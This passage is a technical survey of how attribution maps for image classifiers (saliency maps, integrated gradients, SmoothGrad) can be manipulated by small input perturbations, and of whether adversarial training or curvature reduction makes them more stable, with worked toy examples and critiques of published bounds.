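# Robust training, smoothing and the manipulation of attribution explanations

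## How attribution maps are made and manipulated

A neural network that classifies images returns a label, but the label doesn't show which pixels mattered. Attribution methods try to work this out afterward by scoring how much each input feature (in an image, each pixel) mattered to the model's output. Together, the scores form an attribution map, usually drawn as a heatmap over the input. A clinician might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and an engineer might use one to check whether a model relies on the background instead of the object.

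In 2017 researchers showed that an imperceptible change to an image can produce a different attribution map while the label stays the same. Developers now have several competing defences. They can train the model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss (adversarial training), make the model respond more smoothly to its input, average the explanation over noisy copies of the input, or train on the attributions themselves. Adversarial training was designed to protect the label, and the central question is how far it also stabilises the map.

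### Three attribution methods

A classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The gradient $\nabla_x S_c(x)$ lists, for each feature of the input $x$, how fast that score rises as the feature increases a little. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this list into the saliency map:

$$A_{\text{sal}}(x) = \nabla_x S_c(x)$$

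They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. They took the absolute values of the gradient and, for colour images, the largest value across the channels. Many later papers keep the sign.

The gradient has a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated with the one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU is the activation function $\max(0, z)$, the standard non-linear building block of image networks. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$. The gradient at 2 is therefore zero, and the saliency map gives no credit to the only feature there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients,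 averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input:

$$A_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, this gives $x$ a score of 1, the whole rise. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

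SmoothGrad came from a complaint about looks. Saliency maps are speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate at scales too small to mean anything. They followed a short line between two images that a person could not tell apart, with the model classifying every image on the way correctly, and the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. So they averaged the map over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

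$$A_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x S_c(x + \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad's maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range, and using more than 50 noisy copies of an image made little further difference. The researchers judged this by eye because nobody had a correct map to compare with.

The two-feature function $S(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ is enough to show how the methods behave. A small ReLU network can compute it as $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The baseline is $(0,0)$, and SmoothGrad averages over very many noisy copies of the input, with $\sigma = 0.1$.

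| Input | Output | Saliency map | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| (1, 1.01) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.53, 0.47) |
| (1.01, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.47, 0.53) |

At $(1, 3)$ only the smaller feature matters, and all three methods give it full credit. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost-sharing, would instead split the credit equally, and they concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. Between the last two rows, each feature changes by 0.01 and the output stays the same, yet the saliency map and integrated gradients shift all the credit from one feature to the other. SmoothGrad barely changes, because its noisy copies of the input fall on both sides of the crease where $x_1 = x_2$.

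### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attribution attack looks for such a crease on purpose. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, stated the problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(A(x),\, A(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{class}(x+\delta) = \text{class}(x)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $D$ measures how far apart the two maps are, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the most any pixel may change. The attacker must keep the label unchanged, so a user who watches only the labels sees nothing wrong. An ordinary adversarial example, by contrast, is meant to change the label.

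Much depends on $D$. Four measures recur in the literature.

- Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that are still among the top $k$ after the perturbation.
- Spearman rank correlation compares the whole ordering. Without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the change in rank of feature $i$ and $n$ the number of features.
- Mass-centre shift treats the scores as weights lying on the image and measures how far their centre of gravity travels.
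- Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two maps, taken as vectors.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) added cosine distance to the other three measures because its range does not depend on the number of pixels, which makes results comparable across datasets.

Suppose a map over five features is $(0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04)$ before an attack and $(0.50, 0.30, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10)$ after it. The same two features rank highest in both maps, so the top-2 intersection is 100%. The ranks change from $1,2,3,4,5$ to $1,2,5,4,3$, so $\sum d_i^2 = 8$ and the Spearman correlation is $1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. The correlation indicates substantial damage that the top-2 intersection doesn't detect, but the attack only swapped the values of two features that had little attribution.

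The ranking measures are still commonly used, as is another variant, Kendall's correlation (*Rethinking Robustness*, 2025). *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) instead scores manipulated maps with Pearson correlation and structural similarity, an index that compares local patterns in two images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) counts only changes in the map's direction, because software normally rescales a map before displaying it.

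### The first demonstrations

Ghorbani and colleagues tested saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer. They sampled 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard large collection of labelled images, and ran them through SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained network. Their attacks aimed to lower the scores of the highest-ranked features, to move the map's centre of mass as far as possible, or to concentrate the scores in a chosen region. In every case the label stayed the same and the model's confidence hardly changed. In one example the network still correctly labelled a picture "trailer truck", but the map's focus moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack, but they could still be manipulated.

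Some of the instability appeared even without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 levels, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. By comparison, two unrelated maps would overlap by about 2%, since an ImageNet picture of the usual size has about 50,000 pixels. The researchers also noted that random noise mostly preserved the overall shape of the maps and disturbed only local pockets. Their deliberate perturbations reduced both the overlap and the rank correlation far more than noise did, and the attacks on the centre of mass produced the most visible changes.

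They explained the effect through the input Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For a small perturbation the gradient changes by roughly $H\delta$. A linear model has $H = 0$ and the same map everywhere, so the attack needs some non-linearity. For a simple non-linear score $S(x) = g(w^\top x)$ they derived the relative change in each feature's importance:

$$\frac{w^\top\delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

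If the attacker shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ becomes $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. For a weight vector of length one with $d$ equal entries, this is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so many tiny changes add up when the input has many features. Consistent with this, images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, were harder to attack than ImageNet's larger ones. However, the toy model does not fully support this explanation, because the relative change is the same for every feature. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total, so the normalised map would not change in this model. For it to change, the Hessian has to alter the gradient's direction, not just its length.

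Their paper also contains a caveat that recurs in later disputes. A saliency map correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, both before and after the perturbation, so on this view the network is fragile rather than the map.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) tried a more ambitious attack, which aims to reproduce a map the attacker has chosen. They paired ImageNet pictures at random and perturbed one picture in each pair until its map resembled the other's. For example, a picture of a dog ended up with the explanation of a cat. In their best-known illustration, the target map is a line of text, and the resulting heatmap reads "this explanation was manipulated".

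Dombrowski and colleagues also held more of the output fixed: they penalised any change in the network's whole output, while Ghorbani and colleagues required only that the top label stay the same. In tests on the VGG-16 network, with 100 images for each of six attribution methods, every classification stayed the same and the median change in the output was of the order of $10^{-3}$. The six methods included integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which spreads the output score backwards through the layers using rules specific to the method. Results were comparable on three other architectures and in a test on CIFAR-10. Unlike the 2017 attack, this one did not explicitly limit the size of the perturbation in its objective; Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards that the perturbed images were close to the originals. Success rates from the two set-ups are therefore not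 directly comparable.

Later summaries sometimes overstate the two results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, credits them with showing that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large. However, the difference between normalised maps is bounded. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that the target map can be chosen almost arbitrarily.

The effect has not gone away with newer models. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts saliency maps, integrated gradients and a DeepLIFT variant on ImageNet without access to the model's internals, and without significantly altering the prediction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted manipulation of explanation maps for CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) the inputs are real and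 fake recordings. Perturbations distorted the maps over time and frequency and left the classifications intact, though architectures differed a good deal in how well they resisted. (Some attackers tamper with the model instead of the input, which is a separate threat.)

### Why attackers swap ReLU for Softplus

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the score is linear within each one. The gradient is therefore constant inside a region and jumps at the border, which is the intuition *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives for the 2019 result. This makes saliency maps fragile but also awkward to attack. To find which way to push the input, an attacker needs the derivative of the map, which is a second derivative of the score and is zero almost everywhere for a ReLU network. At $(1, 1.01)$ in the two-feature example, a small enough nudge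 in any direction leaves the saliency map at exactly $(1, 0)$, so the attacker can't tell from the local derivative that the map jumps 0.01 away.

Both early teams got round this in the same way, by replacing ReLU during the search with Softplus, a smooth curve that approximates it:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more sharply the curve bends and the closer it comes to ReLU. With $\beta = 100$ in the example, the saliency map at $(1, 1.01)$ becomes about $(0.73, 0.27)$, and it shifts gradually as the input moves, so there is a slope to follow. The substitution is only an aid to the search: Dombrowski and colleagues tested the finished images on the original ReLU network, and the manipulated maps held up there. (They went on to propose Softplus with a small $\beta$ as a defence, on the strength of a theory about the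 model's curvature.)

Second derivatives are hard to obtain, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* names them as a main reason why evaluating attribution robustness takes so much computation.

### Adversarial training, and two kinds of robustness

Adversarial training addresses the older problem of changed labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

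$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation in the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ that most raises the loss $L$ on an input $x$ with true label $y$. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make that worst-case loss small. In 2017, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks tried. The experiments also showed that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones.

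The attribution map appears nowhere in this formula. What the formula aims at is prediction robustness, meaning that small perturbations leave the predicted class alone. Attribution robustness means that they leave the map nearly alone. Wang and colleagues define it by a local Lipschitz condition: for every input $x'$ within a given radius of $x$,

$$\|A(x) - A(x')\| \le \lambda\, \|x - x'\|$$

and the smaller $\lambda$ is, the more robust the map.

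Neither property implies the other. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" whenever $\min(x_1, x_2) > 0.5$. At $(1, 1.01)$ the prediction is very robust, because flipping it requires moving a feature by at least 0.5. But moving each feature by 0.01, to $(1.01, 1)$, changes the saliency map from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. This makes $\lambda$ at least 100, and it grows without limit as the two features get closer. Conversely, suppose a linear classifier outputs "yes" when $100x_1 - 100x_2$ is positive. Its saliency map is $(100, -100)$ everywhere, so $\lambda$ is zero, but a step from $(1, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1)$ flips the prediction.

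A model that ignores its input would also have a perfectly stable map. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* reports a case in which attribution robustness peaked only after accuracy had fallen to chance, so it scores accuracy alongside stability. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) want the map to stay stable only when the decision does, and to change when an attack changes the decision. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds that a very stable map can still point to a misleading region.

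In real networks, the perturbations that change a prediction may or may not be the ones that change its attribution map. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the prediction score fastest with the direction that changes the map fastest, and concluded that the two can be orthogonal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and almost any two directions in a space that large are nearly orthogonal. Still, adversarial training generates perturbations that raise the loss, and these need not include the ones an attribution attacker would pick.

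## The case that adversarial training stabilises explanations

Adversarial training never uses an attribution map, so the argument that it stabilises explanations is indirect. A network that resists attacks on its label must respond weakly to small changes in the input. Its gradient is therefore small, and a small gradient can vary less. Saliency maps are gradients, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad average gradients, so all three should become more stable. In a 2021 review, Nielsen and colleagues considered the robustness of explanations "tightly coupled" with that of the underlying models.

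### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out the first step of this argument. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss $L$ by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. If the attacker chooses the best perturbation within a budget $\varepsilon$, the change is

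$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} |L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_*$$

The star marks the dual norm, the measure of gradient size that matches the attacker's budget. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the attacker moves along the gradient, and the dual norm is the gradient's Euclidean length. If it limits the change to each pixel, the attacker shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For a gradient of $(3, -4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss rises by 0.05 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

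To first order, training on perturbed inputs is the same as training on clean ones with an added penalty of $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_*$. (Mixing clean and perturbed inputs equally halves the penalty.) For the Euclidean norm, training with this penalty is close to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the approximation on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of one architecture with gradient penalties, with single-step attacks and with the iterative attack that Mądry and colleagues used. Once the training strengths were on a common scale, the different methods gave nearly the same curves for gradient size, vulnerability and accuracy. Vulnerability closely followed average gradient size for every method.

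Adversarial training does shrink gradients, but with two qualifications. The first is that the effect carries over poorly to new images, which are the ones users want explained. As training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images.

The second is that the penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of a class score. For the standard classification loss, Wang and colleagues give a formula that amounts to

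$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_x S_i$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A network that gives the true class a probability of 99.9% has a tiny loss gradient even if its class scores are steep. Training can therefore reduce the penalty partly by making the network more confident, which leaves the gradient in the saliency map as long as before.

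### Clearer, better aligned and sparser maps

Much of the enthusiasm for adversarial training came from plots of loss gradients. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted these gradients for standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would notice, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling for display. The researchers judged this by eye and described the experiments as "only exploratory".

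They suggested that people ignore the small perturbations used in training, so a network that learns to ignore them too will rely on features closer to the ones people use. The same paper illustrates this shift with a toy dataset in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each very weakly correlated with it. A classifier can exceed 99% accuracy by averaging the weak features, so standard training relies on them. But an attacker can reverse all the weak correlations at once, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that is 95% accurate on both clean and attacked inputs, the same accuracy as using the strong feature alone.

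For a linear classifier, the weights are the saliency map, so here the map changes from having a faint score on every weak feature to being dominated by the strong feature. The new map is easier to read but no more stable, because a linear model's map can't be attacked in either case.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual judgement with a number. They defined the alignment between an image and its saliency map as

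$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla_x S(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla_x S(x)\|}$$

which is the length of the image's projection onto the gradient's direction. For a linear two-class model with score $S(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$, the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|\langle w, x\rangle| / \|w\|$, exactly the same quantity. With $w = (3, 4)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, both equal 2. In this case a more robust prediction necessarily comes with a better aligned map. Adding a constant $b$ to the score breaks the equality, because the distance becomes $|\langle w, x\rangle + b|/\|w\|$ while the alignment stays the same.

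Etmann and colleagues tested the relation in real networks, using double backpropagation at different strengths instead of adversarial training. They trained 16 MNIST networks and fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. For each network they estimated the distance to the decision boundary by attacking 1,000 images. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, though on MNIST it levelled off.

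The relation was much weaker for individual images. On MNIST, images with more robust predictions also had better aligned maps, but ImageNet showed no visible correlation. Etmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the projection onto the gradient is positive about as often as negative on ImageNet, so the median of its absolute value measures how widely the values are spread. That spread can grow even if the most robustly classified images don't have the best aligned maps.

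Making a model more robust does not always make its gradients look better. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) used a measure of perceptual similarity to compare models' gradients with the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the data distribution. The match improved as robustness increased, peaked at an intermediate level and then worsened. On small ImageNet images, excessively robust models also lost accuracy.

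A third property is sparseness, meaning that a few features carry most of the attribution. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analysed one-layer networks, whose loss has the form $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$ with the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1. If the attacker may change each feature by $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss is

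$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\big)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Every unit of weight now costs $\varepsilon$, however little its feature helps. Chalasani and colleagues showed that the average training step shrinks the weights of features whose link to the label is weaker than $\varepsilon$. In these networks integrated gradients divide the credit in proportion to $(x_i - x'_i)w_i$, so sparse weights give sparse maps.

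They then measured sparseness with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer features dominate. For comparison, they trained networks with a penalty on $\|w\|_1$, the usual way to obtain sparse weights. The table gives their results for integrated gradients, relative to standard training. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and the last two datasets contain tabular data on mushrooms and emails.

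| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, weight penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On the two tabular datasets, where the models have one layer, the weight penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. On the image datasets, where the networks are deep, adversarial training gave much sparser maps. The one-layer theory doesn't explain that difference.

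None of these three teams attacked a map in their main experiments, and a map can be sparse and well aligned yet easy to manipulate. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is again an example. At $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1)$, its saliency maps are as sparse as possible and the alignment is 1, yet the two maps highlight different features.

### Whether small gradients are stable gradients

Chalasani and colleagues also proved a result about stability. They wanted to penalise the largest change in integrated gradients between an input $x$ and any neighbour $x'$, with the baseline $u$ held fixed:

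$$\max_{x'}\,\|A_{\text{IG}}(x'; u) - A_{\text{IG}}(x; u)\|_1$$

They replaced this with $\max_{x'}\|A_{\text{IG}}(x; x')\|_1$, which uses the neighbour $x'$ as the baseline and attributes the loss. For one-layer networks with common convex losses, this expression equals the largest rise in loss that an attacker can cause, so standard training with this stability penalty is identical to adversarial training.

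The proof is correct, but the substituted expression can miss most of the change in the attributions. Chalasani and colleagues justify the substitution by intuition, saying the two expressions are "not too different". They are very different for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which needs a hidden layer. Between $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1)$, integrated gradients with the baseline $(0, 0)$ change by a total of 2 in absolute value. With one point as the baseline for the other, the attributions are 0.005 and −0.005, a total of only 0.01. One-layer networks are also an easy case, because with the usual increasing activation functions their normalised saliency map is the same for every input, as in the toy model of Ghorbani and colleagues.

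Wang and colleagues state a more general result. In their Theorem 1, they state that if the model's score has Lipschitz constant $L$ near $x$, then the saliency map is robust with $\lambda = O(L)$, meaning that $\lambda$ is at most a fixed multiple of $L$. For a smooth function, $L$ is the length of the longest gradient in that neighbourhood. If the theorem were true, shrinking the gradient would be enough to stabilise the map.

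The proof takes the neighbour $x^*$ at which the map changes most relative to the distance. Neither gradient is longer than $L$, so they differ by at most $2L$. Dividing by the distance gives

$$\lambda \le \frac{2L}{\|x - x^*\|}$$

and Wang and colleagues conclude that $\lambda$ is proportional to $L$. But $x^*$ depends on the function, and it can lie arbitrarily close to $x$, in which case the right-hand side is arbitrarily large.

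A one-dimensional function shows what can go wrong. For $e > 0$, let

$$f(x) = \sqrt{x^2 + e^2}, \qquad f'(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+e^2}}, \qquad f''(0) = \frac{1}{e}$$

The graph is a V with a rounded tip, and $e$ sets how tight the curve is. The slope stays between −1 and 1, so $L$ never exceeds 1.

| $e$ | Slope at −0.01 | Slope at 0.01 | $f''(0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 10 |
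| 0.01 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 100 |
| 0.001 | −0.995 | 0.995 | 1,000 |

At $x = 0$ the robustness constant $\lambda$ is $1/e$, which grows without limit as $e$ shrinks, so no fixed multiple of $L$ can bound it and the theorem is false as stated. The function also meets the proof's smoothness condition. ReLU networks, which Wang and colleagues assume by default, do not meet it, and they behave even worse because their slope can jump. For example, as $e$ goes to zero, $f$ approaches $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at $x = 0$.

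In one sense, $\lambda$ is proportional to $L$, since multiplying a function by 0.01 also multiplies both of them by 0.01. However, this doesn't help a user who looks at a rescaled heatmap.

What does follow from $L$ is a cap on the total change of the gradient:

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\| \le 2L$$

This bound holds for every pair of points in the neighbourhood where $L$ applies, provided the gradient exists at both. If training cuts $L$ to a tenth of its previous value, the bound on the change in the raw gradient also falls to a tenth. This helps anyone who uses the raw values, for instance to estimate how far the output will move.

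The cap on gradient change does not protect a displayed map, because software normalises the map first. The function $0.01f$ with $e = 0.001$ has $L = 0.01$, so its gradient can change by at most 0.02. Between −0.01 and 0.01 its slope goes from −0.00995 to 0.00995, which is within the cap, but the normalised map reverses from −1 to 1. Some displays drop the sign and would hide this reversal, but they would still show the change in $0.01\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose map moves from $(0.01, 0)$ to $(0, 0.01)$. Top-$k$ intersection, rank correlation and cosine distance all ignore the map's overall scale, so they would give the same scores as for the function a hundred times as steep.

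For a small perturbation $\delta$, the map's direction changes by at most about $\|H\delta\| / \|\nabla S\|$, where $H$ is the input Hessian. A smaller gradient raises this bound, so training lowers it only by reducing the curvature by a larger factor than it reduces the gradient.

### Whether trained networks are nearly linear

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that nobody trains a network to compute $\sqrt{x^2 + e^2}$. Their case depends on whether real networks curve sharply near real data, and networks may become more nearly linear there as they become more robust. Wang and colleagues measured lower cosine distances under attack after adversarial training, so the claim is worth considering even though the theorem fails.

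Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. If the loss curved strongly within the attacker's budget, an iterative attack could follow the changing gradient and do more damage than the first-order formula predicts. In their CIFAR-10 tests, gradient penalties protected against iterative attacks about as well as adversarial training did, which suggests that the first-order term dominates.

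Those attacks, however, changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255, while the attribution attacks of Wang and colleagues used budgets of 2 to 16 levels. A loss can also stay close to a linear function without having a stable gradient. For example, adding $e\sin(x/e)$ to a function changes its value by at most $e$, but changes its slope by up to 1 in either direction, however small $e$ is.

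Etmann and colleagues measured linearity more directly. At any input, a ReLU network's score is the sum of a linear term $\langle x, \nabla_x S(x)\rangle$ and a constant from its bias parameters. They compared the linear term with the whole score, using the difference between the predicted class and its closest rival. On ImageNet, the median linear term grew from about 40% of the median score in the least robust network to almost 100% in the most robust. They conjectured that the gradient penalty makes such networks more linear. On MNIST, the ratio instead fell from near 1 to below one half in the most robust networks.

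We can infer little about attribution attacks from either trend, because the ratio doesn't measure curvature. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ has no constant term, so it scores 100%, although its map flips where $x_1 = x_2$. A linear function plus a large constant scores poorly, even though its map never changes.

Another of their results supports the defenders better. They estimated the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient at the image alone, and on both datasets this estimate correlated closely with the distance that a strong iterative attack needed. The linear approximation is therefore informative well beyond the immediate neighbourhood of an image. However, the test covers only the distance to one boundary, so it does not show whether the gradient keeps its direction along the way.

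Some methods for robust prediction enlarge the network's linear regions. Wang and colleagues cite a provable defence by Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein that pushes the borders of a ReLU network's linear regions away from the training points. The saliency map is constant inside such a region, so a larger region directly protects the map. Standard adversarial training has no term that does this, and Wang and colleagues note that provable defences do not yet scale to large models.

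They also ask whether adversarial training reduces curvature anyway. Taking the expansion of the loss one step further, an attacker with a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ can raise it by at most about

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\max_i|\xi_i|$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian, which measure its curvature in different directions. High curvature can therefore add to the worst-case loss, and training has some reason to lower it. At the radius of 0.25 that Wang and colleagues used for adversarial training, the gradient term has a weight of 0.25 and the curvature term a weight of 0.03. Citing Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, they accept that the higher-order terms contribute very little. This weakens the defenders' reply, because their best evidence for near-linearity is that the first-order term explains almost all of the damage. If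 it does, reducing the curvature further would barely lower the training loss, and adversarial training puts little pressure on the quantity that makes maps unstable.

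## The case for reducing the model's curvature

A saliency map changes under attack because the gradient changes as the input moves, and curvature measures how fast it changes. This suggests that a defence should lower curvature directly rather than rely on smaller gradients to reduce it. The theory behind this is sounder than the Lipschitz argument, but it requires low curvature throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Training can penalise curvature only at individual points, and in a ReLU network the class score has zero curvature at almost all of them, which leaves nothing to penalise there.

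### How curvature limits the change in a map

Dombrowski and colleagues started from their own attack, which keeps the network's output almost constant, so the original and perturbed images lie on nearly the same level surface, the set of inputs that share one output value. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. If the surface is flat, the gradient points the same way everywhere on it, and an attacker who stays on the surface can't change the map's direction. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the level surface at output 1 is an L-shaped line with its corner at $(1,1)$. The gradient is $(1,0)$ on one arm and $(0,1)$ on the other, so an attacker can change the map's direction by moving the input from one arm to the other.

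To make this precise, they scale the gradient to length one, $n(x) = \nabla S(x)/\|\nabla S(x)\|$, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels alone. The principal curvatures at a point are the rates at which $n$ turns as the input moves along the surface in different directions. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest of them in absolute value anywhere in the neighbourhood, then

$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(x, x') \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(x, x')$$

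Here $d_g$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path from $x$ to $x'$ along the surface. The map can change by at most the surface's maximum curvature times this distance. The theorem covers networks with Softplus activations, and the constant $C$ depends on their weights. The theorem also requires that the surface is connected near $x$ and that the gradient there has length at least $\ell$, for some positive $\ell$.

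The first inequality follows from adding up the turns along the path. For the second, Dombrowski and colleagues show that the principal curvatures come from the input Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. The second derivative of Softplus is at most $\beta/4$, which limits the Hessian to a multiple of $\beta$. Dividing by the gradient gives $C$ a factor of $1/\ell$, so here too a smaller gradient alone loosens the bound.

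Replacing ReLU with Softplus in the two-feature example illustrates the bound. The function becomes $x_1 - \text{softplus}_\beta(x_1 - x_2)$, and the largest curvature of its level surfaces is $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. The table compares the normalised maps at $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1)$, where the function's outputs are still equal.

| $\beta$ | Largest curvature | Bound on the change | Actual change | Output at (1, 1.01) |
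|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 707 | 13.4 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 71 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Two vectors of length one can differ by at most 2, so the bound is useless at $\beta = 1{,}000$. It is almost exact at $\beta = 10$ and below. At $\beta = 1$ the map is very stable, but the last column shows that smoothing has changed the function so much that it no longer computes a minimum.

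Two inputs can also be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that such inputs can have drastically different maps. The theorem also does not cover attackers who preserve only the label, because they can leave the surface.

A second bound avoids both problems. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, add up the Hessian along any path between the two inputs, whether or not the output stays constant on the way. If $H^*$ is an upper limit on the Hessian's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the straight path gives

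$$\|\nabla S(x) - \nabla S(x')\| \le H^* \|x - x'\|$$

Like the Lipschitz bound, however, this one covers only the raw gradient and not the rescaled map that a user sees.

Wang and colleagues state a similar result as their Theorem 3. Within a distance $r$ of $x$,

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\nabla S(x) - \nabla S(x')\| \;\le\; r\,\max_i|\xi_i|$$

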